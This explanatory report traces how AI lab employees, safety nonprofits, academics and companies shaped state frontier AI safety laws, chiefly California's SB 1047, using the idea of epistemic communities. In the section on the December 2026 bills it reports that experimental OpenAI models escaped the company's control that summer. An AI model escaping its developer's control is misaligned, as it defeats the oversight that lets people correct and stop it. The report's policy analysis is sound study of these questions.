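# How AI Lab Employees and Local Research Communities Influence State AI Safety Laws

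## The bills, the people and the idea of an epistemic community

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have debated or passed laws on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. California's 2025 statute counts harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A model could cause such harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

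Most of those companies work in or near San Francisco, and so do many of the people who argued over the laws. Lab employees (current and former workers at the companies, speaking for themselves) signed letters and talked to reporters. Small nonprofits helped write bills. Professors at Berkeley and Stanford took sides, sometimes against their own colleagues. Programmers and startup founders warned that the rules would hurt them, and unions and student groups lobbied governors. It is hard to tell how much any of them changed the law, because in the same months the companies were also lobbying, the federal government was threatening to override state laws, and accidents with AI systems were in the news.

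### Why the states, and the federal attempts to stop them

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The nearest federal equivalent was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in early 2025 and replaced it with an order on removing barriers to American AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

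California had acted before the revocation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, said that his 2024 bill drew heavily on Biden's order and that he acted because there was no unified federal law. The state had done the same earlier with consumer privacy and net neutrality. A Californian law can also affect companies based elsewhere. Wiener's bill would have covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and a large AI company cannot easily give up a market of nearly 40 million people.

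Governors have since made federal inaction their standard justification. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes the governor of Illinois as saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked Congress in November 2026 to adopt his state's new recommendations or treat them as a minimum. Both men are Democrats with an obvious interest in blaming a Republican president, but the gap they point to is real.

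Congress could close that gap with a federal statute that pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. In 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress twice tried to pre-empt state AI laws without putting much federal regulation in their place. That summer they proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget package known as the "Big Beautiful Bill", but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They tried again late in the year, during work on the annual defence bill, and that moratorium also failed, according to Arroyo (2025) in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. Opposition came from the right as much as the left. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had "face-planted twice" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

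Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the document works by giving instructions to federal agencies. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out several lines of attack:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate commerce between states.
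- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs.
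- Two White House advisers were to draft a pre-emptive statute for Congress. Their draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure (with some exceptions) and on the state's own purchases of AI.

The order could affect frontier safety laws, although the only state law it specifically criticizes is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Frontier safety laws consist largely of duties to disclose and report, and the commerce secretary's list had to include any law that compels disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. The order's named exceptions also don't include catastrophic risk.

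The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026. New York's governor still signed a frontier law eight days after the order, and Illinois passed one the following May. But the threat of a federal lawsuit makes influence harder to trace, because a legislator who softens a clause may have listened to an open-source developer or may simply want a text that will survive in court.

### The bills

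Several of these laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047 added a second condition, a training cost above $100 million. The later state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Bill | Legislative dates | Main requirement | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Introduced 7 February 2024; final votes 28 and 29 August 2024 | Write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable care against critical harms, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
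| SB 53, California | Introduced 7 January 2025; final vote 13 September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Introduced 5 March 2025; passed June 2025 | Publish a detailed safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition of amendments, with effect expected from 1 January 2027 |
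| SB 315, Illinois | Passed May 2026 | Write a risk framework, report on large-scale risks, undergo a yearly independent audit | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, California (Senator Becker) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Publish monthly reports on computing power, accept limits on self-improving AI | Pending |
| Pause bill, California (Senator McNerney) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Temporarily stop developing self-improving AI | Pending |
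| Oversight bill, California (Senator McNerney) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Submit to continuous human oversight by outside evaluators | Pending |

The bills became less demanding, then more demanding again. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, while the laws of 2025 mostly required only disclosure. Illinois brought back the outside audit, which ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists among the main duties. The California bills of December 2026 go further than SB 1047 because they would restrict research inside the companies.

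The bills target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Reports differ on when Josh Becker's bill would limit computing power. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill caps the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office adjusts the cap every quarter. According to a report the next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office would set limits only after certain regulatory findings. A standing cap would be much stricter. Committees may change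 the bill before a vote.

Newsom's position has changed considerably. In 2024 he vetoed a bill with outside audits and a shutdown requirement, objecting that it singled out models by size and ignored where people used them. In November 2026 his administration recommended independent testing at every stage of development and state powers to order an immediate shutdown and cap self-improvement. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

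### From author to governor

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation or official that proposes the bill or helps to draft and promote it. Sponsors can't vote on the bill, but they often know its text better than most legislators do. In New York, the sponsors are the legislators who carry the bill, in this case Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores.

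After the author introduces a bill, it goes to one or more policy committees in the author's house, where supporters and opponents testify and members can demand changes in exchange for their votes. If the bill would cost the state money, an appropriations committee examines it too. To pass on the floor, it then needs a majority of the house's full membership, which is 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The other house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house votes on the changes.

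SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August after advice from industry. The Assembly passed the new text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. The governor then vetoed the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The bill's 48 Assembly votes were six short of that, and California's legislature had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

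New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act after first proposing a near-complete rewrite on the Californian model. A bill's wording can therefore change long after both houses have voted, so anyone who wants to influence it has reason to keep contacting the governor's office.

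### The people

Lab employees have the most unusual claim to a legislator's attention because they have seen models and working practices that outsiders have not. They often disagree with their employers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders supported it. In December 2026, Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee who now runs a safety research firm, spoke about the dangers of self-improving AI in support of Becker's bill.

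The Bay Area's safety nonprofits do more of the drafting and lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, sponsored the first frontier bill, SB 1047, together with Encode, which began as a youth movement, and Economic Security California, which works mainly on economic policy. Encode is also a sponsor of the latest frontier bill, Becker's, alongside the Secure AI Project and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

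University researchers have not formed a bloc. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell supported SB 1047 and Ion Stoica opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of research, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it too, and in his veto announcement Newsom named her among the experts who would advise him on next steps.

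Open-source developers publish models or code that anyone may download and alter. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 worried them because nobody can switch off a copy running on a stranger's machine. Wiener narrowed the requirement after they complained. Startup founders, some of whom build on those open models, argued that heavy rules would entrench the largest companies. The bill's defenders replied that it did not cover models costing less than $100 million to train, and that it covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) only when that cost more than $10 million.

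Local campaigners claim no special knowledge of AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's organisations wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement. These campaigners have the attention of voters, which a governor may well value more than a technical argument.

### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Political scientists have an established idea for expert groups that shape policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue on international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. The members may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

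1. Values, which give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about where a problem comes from and which policies would change it.
3. Notions of validity, meaning agreed standards for weighing and testing claims in their field.
4. A policy enterprise, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off.

Haas traces the power of epistemic communities to uncertainty. Officials who cannot judge the consequences of a decision need more than raw data, so they look for experts to interpret the problem for them. Those experts can frame the question and suggest where the officials' interests lie. If they also win posts inside the administration, their outlook can outlast the original crisis. Haas had ozone depletion and nuclear arms control in mind, but a state senator considering a bill on model training is in much the same position.

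An interest group can do many of these things. A trade association, for example, may hire experts, draft clauses and care sincerely about the public. But a shared stake in the outcome unites its members, and they need not agree on how a problem arises or on what would prove them wrong. Members of an epistemic community must agree on both. So when the evidence contradicts their advice, experts who take their own standards seriously should change it, whereas an association can keep its position and look for a new argument.

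This test is hard to apply to people in the AI debate. A lab employee may hold sincere causal beliefs about dangerous models and also own shares in the company that builds them. The safety nonprofits come close to Haas's description, but they also sponsor bills and count votes, as lobbies do. Open-source developers have their own values and causal beliefs, such as the belief that software is safer when many people can inspect it, so California may contain two rival communities of experts. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about validity. The bill's supporters thought a legislature could reasonably act on forecasts about models "not yet known to exist", while many opponents wanted evidence of harm first.

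The research tradition offers limited help with such cases. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had hardly developed since the original volume and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Haas accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and he cited a study of post-war economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". A bill may still be outside that whirl when it passes one house by 32 to 1, but not once members of Congress are writing to the governor about it.

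### Four places to look for influence

Experts can affect a state law at four points. They can get the subject onto the agenda so that a legislator decides to write a bill, shape the bill's wording, move votes in committee or on the floor, and sway the governor. Success at one point is weak evidence of success at another. The sponsors of SB 1047 got a bill on their subject, with a text they could support, and it passed with comfortable majorities, but the governor vetoed it.

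Inferring influence from the timing of events can easily mislead. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but that doesn't show she was responding to him. New York's governor had to act before the end of the year or let the bill die, so a decision was due in December regardless of the order. In the California Senate, opposition to SB 1047 grew from one senator in May to nine in August, although Wiener had softened the bill in between. Researchers sent letters, companies lobbied and well-known members of Congress objected that summer, so any of these may have caused the increase.

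The bills of December 2026 have even more possible causes. That summer, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control. Newsom ordered a review in September, Bonta sued OpenAI in November, and the review's recommendations came out on 18 November. Becker announced his bill on 4 December, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, and introduced it on the first day of the new session, a date set by the legislative calendar. Adler's support for the bill is good evidence of an alliance by that point, but weak evidence that lab employees caused the bill.

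Dates are more useful for ruling out claims of influence than for proving them. Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, so no letter from the summer of 2024 can have put the subject on his agenda. But a letter can influence a bill before it is sent if a politician expects it. A bill's author may, for example, drop a clause in spring to avoid a letter he expects in August.

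Process tracing is the usual remedy. The researcher breaks a causal claim about a single case into the steps it implies and checks whether each step left a trace. If a nonprofit supplied a clause, for example, it should have had the idea before the bill appeared, someone should have passed the idea to the bill author's staff, and the clause should resemble what they received. If the staff never had the proposal, the claim is very doubtful. If they did have it, the claim remains possible, but so do other explanations, since staff receive many proposals that they never use. A distinctive phrase that occurs in the nonprofit's draft, then in the bill, and nowhere else would be much stronger evidence, because such a match would be unlikely if the claim were false.

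Finding the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a nonprofit's memo and then in SB 1047 would prove very little about the nonprofit's influence, because Biden's executive order had already used the same number and Wiener openly drew on that order. One would then have to ask who persuaded the White House to use it.

Haas and his colleagues also traced what expert communities did. They compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. American states seem well suited to such comparisons, except that they copy one another. Dougherty reports that the Illinois law mirrors those of California and New York, so a clause in it may be there because somebody won an argument in California a year earlier.

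## Who drafted and amended California's 2024 bill

Scott Wiener chose the subject of SB 1047 after talking to AI researchers in San Francisco, and three sponsors supplied much of the technical detail. Committee staff rewrote large parts of the text in June 2024, and in August Wiener accepted many requests from Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated. Most of these people left written records, so readers can compare what they asked for with the bill's text before and after those requests.

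### How the idea reached Wiener

Many lab employees are Wiener's constituents. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, he said SB 1047 grew out of conversations with people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, who had asked to talk to him about safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He recalled that at a series of dinners and salons, they described the promise of their work but also worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges.

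Two supporters of the bill give similar accounts of its origins. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener became interested by talking to people in San Francisco, where AI risk is a common topic at parties. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, says the author's former girlfriend agreed to explain AI risk to a state senator and planned her pitch in the car. Some months later, she heard that he had taken it seriously.

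Calvin's account is somewhat more credible because he could have claimed the idea for his own organisation and did not. So local researchers probably did put the subject on Wiener's agenda. But all three accounts come from supporters of the bill, and Wiener gave his in October 2025, just after his second frontier bill became law, when a story about worried insiders seeking him out would have flattered him. Nobody has named the lab employees at those dinners, so it is hard to know how many there were or whether they wanted anything as specific as a bill.

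Wiener published his outline in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill" that imposed no duties. He says he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. Before introducing SB 1047 the following February, he also sent a draft to people who later opposed it, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. He has declined to name them.

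Wiener also remembers near silence for the first three months after he introduced the bill, but the committee papers show that industry lobbyists objected sooner. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on 2 April, less than two months after its introduction, it already had detailed objections from a coalition of trade associations and from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Founders and investors may well have been paying no attention at that point.

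### The sponsors and the work they supplied

After the outline was published, Wiener looked for organisations to help him turn it into full legislation. According to Calvin, Wiener approached the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (which committee papers also call Economic Security Project Action). Calvin described their job as putting "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He said Wiener also worked through the details closely himself, whereas some legislators leave them to staff.

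The Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, brought technical knowledge. The bill's main categories of harm (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems causing havoc on their own) follow Biden's executive order, as Calvin acknowledged. In its letter to the Senate committee, the Center cited its 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement was awkward for the industry to dismiss because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

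Economic Security cared about competition and defended a clause that would have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and models that startups needed and could favour their own partners. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for academics and startups, and guesses that the sponsors agreed to combine their wish lists. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised CalCompute.

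Encode Justice, the youth movement, did more of the public campaigning. It wrote to both committees, its staff spoke to reporters, and late in the campaign it recruited more than a hundred actors to support the bill, according to the policy writer Dean Ball.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed a theory of this kind of help in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Older theories held that lobbyists buy votes, with donations for example, or change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff pointed out that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or persuade. In their theory, lobbyists help these legislators, who have many goals and very little staff time. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence on one issue lets a legislator get more done on it, without changing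 the legislator's opinion.

Calvin's account fits the theory well. Wiener chose the subject, published an outline and only then looked for help. Evidence that a sponsor had brought a finished bill to a senator with no interest in AI would have counted against the theory. It fits the lab employees at the salons much less well, since they seem to have changed what Wiener cared about, which is ordinary persuasion. The theory may also understate the sponsors' role, because a legislator who relies on outsiders for technical definitions can't easily tell which of their choices reflect a view of the problem that other experts would dispute.

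### What committee staff changed in June

The April text required developers to decide, before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether they could rule out certain dangerous capabilities. Those that could were exempt from most of the other duties once they certified this under penalty of perjury. The others had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut down every copy of the model. By early June Wiener had renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and added to the compute threshold a condition that training cost more than $100 million.

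The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then proposed many amendments of its own for a hearing on 18 June, with a 36-page analysis that quotes the letters its staff had received. In several places, the staff describe an objection and explain what they did about it.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of trade associations, had complained that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, and could not claim the exemption after training had begun. The staff agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, which required every developer of a covered model to assess the model's risks. CalChamber's complaint therefore led to more duties for its own members.

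CalChamber had more success with the shutdown requirement, which had also alarmed open-source developers. The committee limited the requirement to copies of the model that the developer controls, and allowed companies to build the shutdown into the hardware instead of the model.

The mandatory audits originated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the spring it had asked for either state or independent audits, because companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff approved of the suggestion and passed it on to Wiener, and the Assembly committee made outside audits compulsory from 2028, a date the final text changed to 2026. The institute supported the bill but did not sponsor it. Its request to drop the rule that a cyberattack counted only if it did at least $500 million of damage failed. The amended text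 also counted cyberattacks that caused mass casualties, but kept the $500 million figure for damage.

Some of the June changes seem to have been the staff's own idea. They worried that models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations might one day be dangerous, or that models above that threshold might turn out to be harmless, so they gave a new state agency the power to change it. Their analysis supports this with figures on the training of existing models and cites no outside request. The legislature therefore did not depend wholly on lobbyists for technical arguments.

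### Anthropic's offer and the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic listed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic might or might not support the bill.

The company objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, it said, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. It wanted the state to make companies publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but let them decide what it contained. In its view, a company whose weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe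 should share the liability.

Anthropic accepted that this liability should extend to misuse by customers. It wrote that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans because the maker could not have prevented them, but that a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help. CalChamber disagreed, arguing that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm.

Wiener published his amendments on 15 August, when the bill came out of the Appropriations Committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them clause by clause with the sponsors' reasons. The table shows the main amendments, the June text, and who had asked for a change.

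| Subject | Text in June 2024 | Text after 15 August 2024 | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks, and the board grows to nine | Anthropic; some startup founders |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety protocol | Anthropic; CalChamber, which doubted that anyone could give the assurance |
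| Penalties before harm | Civil penalties possible even if nobody had come to harm | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier | Anthropic |
| Perjury | Certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Y Combinator and more than 130 founders; CalChamber; Anthropic |
| Fine-tuned models | Whoever fine-tunes a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations becomes its developer; the division may change the figure from 2027 | The fine-tuning must also cost at least $10 million, a figure no agency may change | Open-source developers; Anthropic |
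| Harm done by others, including with open models | Covers harm that a model "caused or enabled" | Covers harm only if the developer's model caused or materially enabled it | Meta; CalChamber |
| Uniform prices | Cloud companies and developers must publish them | Dropped | Anthropic; startups and larger companies |
| CalCompute | Run by the Department of Technology | Moved to the University of California | The Assembly privacy committee |

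Anthropic is often mentioned in connection with the amendments, which came only three weeks after its letter. The closest match between the two is the $10 million figure. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Because every covered model cost more than $100 million, the percentage would always have set the threshold. Somebody who spent $50 million fine-tuning a billion-dollar model would have avoided a developer's duties under Anthropic's rule but could have faced them under the amended bill. Wiener's office seems to have adopted Anthropic's $10 million figure without the percentage, although someone else may have suggested that figure too.

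Other matches are weaker evidence. Anthropic asked that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, but the June text already listed almost the same considerations in a passage on model jury instructions. The June amendments had also placed the Frontier Model Division inside the Government Operations Agency, so the agency was an obvious choice to take over the division's work once the division was removed.

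There are several possible reasons the division was dropped, and any of them might have been enough. Calvin's overview attributes the change to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". In his podcast interview the same month, he mentioned both Anthropic's doubts about whether California could run such a body and the state's budget deficit, which gave the Appropriations Committee its own reason to cut costs. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Wiener had told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the division.

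The amendments removed uniform pricing, even though Economic Security, one of the bill's sponsors, had defended it at length in April. Anthropic also failed to get several changes it wanted. The amended bill still required cloud companies to check their customers' identity, and it still gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted. It also made audits stricter by letting the Government Operations Agency write binding rules for auditors.

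Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged the new text to be about halfway between the old bill and the one the company had proposed, and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He said the company was not certain of this and listed its remaining concerns, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Astral Codex Ten later counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which slightly overstates the company's position, since Amodei never asked Newsom in the letter to sign the bill.

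This was closer to bargaining than to subsidy. Anthropic brought knowledge that few legislators had, and its account of how its own safety policy had worked in practice was the kind of evidence an expert would offer. But it offered its public support in exchange for changes, and it used its knowledge to argue for a bill that would have left it freer. When it endorsed the 2025 law a year later, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. This was harsher than the assessment Amodei had given the governor while the 2024 bill could still become law.

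### The opposition that remained

None of the leading AI labs appears by name in the June list of registered opponents. The list includes trade associations that have technology companies as members, and groups with no obvious interest in AI, such as the Flasher Barricade Association. The supporters' list includes dozens of small AI startups and safety groups, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, two research nonprofits in Berkeley.

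The companies stated their own positions over the summer. Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models like its own Llama. According to The Markup, Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener replied that the perjury clause applied only to people who lied to the state about their models. Calvin thought the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

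OpenAI came out against the bill late. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the same day as Amodei's letter to Newsom. He said the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set rules on frontier models because of the national security implications. Wiener replied that the letter contained no criticism of any specific provision.

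Several Democrats in Congress also objected. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, she supported some of the bill's provisions but cited Meta's decision to withhold a Llama model from the European Union because of EU regulations. Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi objected later. Pelosi relied on an article by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of many academics who took a public position on the bill.

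Calvin noticed that the opposition grew louder as the bill became milder. He suspected that many opponents objected to any regulation of models and feared that one law would lead to others. Some of the August letters support his suspicion. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated a week after the amendments, says the bill is premature, duplicates federal work and endangers open-source AI. These arguments apply to almost any state law on frontier models, and no amendment could have resolved most of them.

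But some critics did want different text and felt ignored. The Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had given Wiener feedback by phone, but Wiener had said little and the changes did not address his concerns. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, said he had read every version and the bill was essentially the same. Both spoke in July, before Wiener removed the perjury clause that Jeffries had singled out. Wiener told Goldman that he had accepted some of the industry's suggestions and rejected others he disagreed with.

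### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024, opponents accused Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. A law that required developers to test their models and hire auditors might bring such a company customers, so critics argued that a sponsor of the bill stood to profit from it.

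Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares. He said he wanted to send a clear signal, and he challenged the billionaire investors on the other side to prove their motives by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten regards the accusation as trolling and values the shares at about $20 million.

The sequence of drafts makes the charge look weaker. Early versions, which the sponsors helped to write, mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate" and made accreditation of auditors voluntary. The compulsory audit, the clause most useful to a testing company, came later, and according to the public papers it originated with the Future of Life Institute's letter and committee staff. The Action Fund could still have encouraged the change in private, and the fact that Hendrycks gave up the shares in July doesn't show what he had hoped for in February. Other experts also had financial interests. Ion Stoica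 of Berkeley, who opposed the bill, had co-founded the AI company Databricks, and Li had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

### The votes and the veto

The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. On the evening of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9. Those 41 votes were exactly the majority the bill needed. The final count is higher because Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call, so long as they don't change the outcome. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* includes Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the two Assembly committees that had changed the text most, and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

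Wiener called Newsom's veto message the longest he had ever seen. If the opponents' arguments persuaded the governor, his reasons should resemble theirs.

The complaint that the bill judged models by their size and not by their use resembled earlier objections. CalChamber had complained in June that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Ng and Jeffries had both told Goldman that they preferred rules on particular uses.

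Newsom also wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a strange argument for a veto that the industry had asked for, because opponents had spent months demanding that the bill cover fewer models. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone holds the view Newsom expressed. That is an exaggeration, because the Assembly committee's staff had raised a similar worry. They admitted that the legislature might have to lower the $100 million floor if dangerous models became cheap to train, but they treated this as a reason to revise the law later rather than to reject it, as Newsom did.

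His demand for adaptable, evidence-based rules was widely shared by then. The U.S. Chamber had called the bill premature. Amodei had also said in June that it came too early, but by August he thought the amended text was workable.

Newsom also explicitly rejected the argument that California had no role in addressing AI risks that affect national security, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber had both relied heavily on the argument that the federal government should handle the matter. If OpenAI's letter influenced him at all, it was for reasons other than those OpenAI gave.

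Newsom's doubts predated the summer's letters. At a symposium in May, he warned that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated, though he also said that the state had an obligation to lead. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, suggests that wealthy allies influenced him instead. It names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Lobbying by a donor might explain why some of the reasons in the veto message fit the debate so badly, but so might a desire to reject a safety bill without sounding soft on safety. Newsom announced a panel of experts on the day of the veto.

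### Conversations outside the record

Much of the work on SB 1047 happened in meetings without minutes. The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills whose fate it announces in a single hearing without debate. Members and staff settle the amendments privately beforehand. The public record includes Anthropic's letter to Wicks and the text released three weeks later, but not the talks in between or whether anyone else called.

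The governor's office's influence is even harder to trace. Wiener told Goldman in July that his staff were in touch with the administration and would love to have its feedback. Newsom's advisers did not say publicly what kind of bill he would sign. Wiener may have softened a clause in August to please Newsom, but no document records what Newsom wanted.

The same gap limits what is known about Wiener's sources. In February 2024 he told Semafor that there had been concern about the safety protocols of one large corporation, which he refused to name. Somebody must have told him that, quite possibly a lab employee, and that information may have mattered more to him than any letter in the committee's files.

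Written records therefore show some kinds of influence better than others. CalChamber's lawyers objected to particular phrases, so its words appear in two committee analyses and a reader can trace what happened to them. The researchers at the 2023 dinners didn't ask for particular phrases. If they persuaded Wiener to write the bill, they had more effect than CalChamber did, but the only written evidence of it is what he and his allies said later.

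## Signed letters for and against, and what surveys add

An open letter leaves a better record than a private meeting because it has a date, a request and a list of names. But its organisers choose whom to ask, and people who disagree do not sign. The letters about SB 1047 are therefore good evidence of which arguments reached politicians and when, but much poorer evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believed.

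### The letters on SB 1047

Startup founders and free-market groups were the first to write letters. LAist reports that more than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports more than 140 companies. Organisations and individuals also signed the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

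Academics joined the debate in early August, when the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Li (2024) attacked the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published in the magazine Fortune. The next day, four professors supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), calling it the "bare minimum" for regulating AI effectively. That week CalChamber (2024) publicised a statement against the bill by academics from seven University of California campuses, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that researchers from more than 20 other institutions had joined them.

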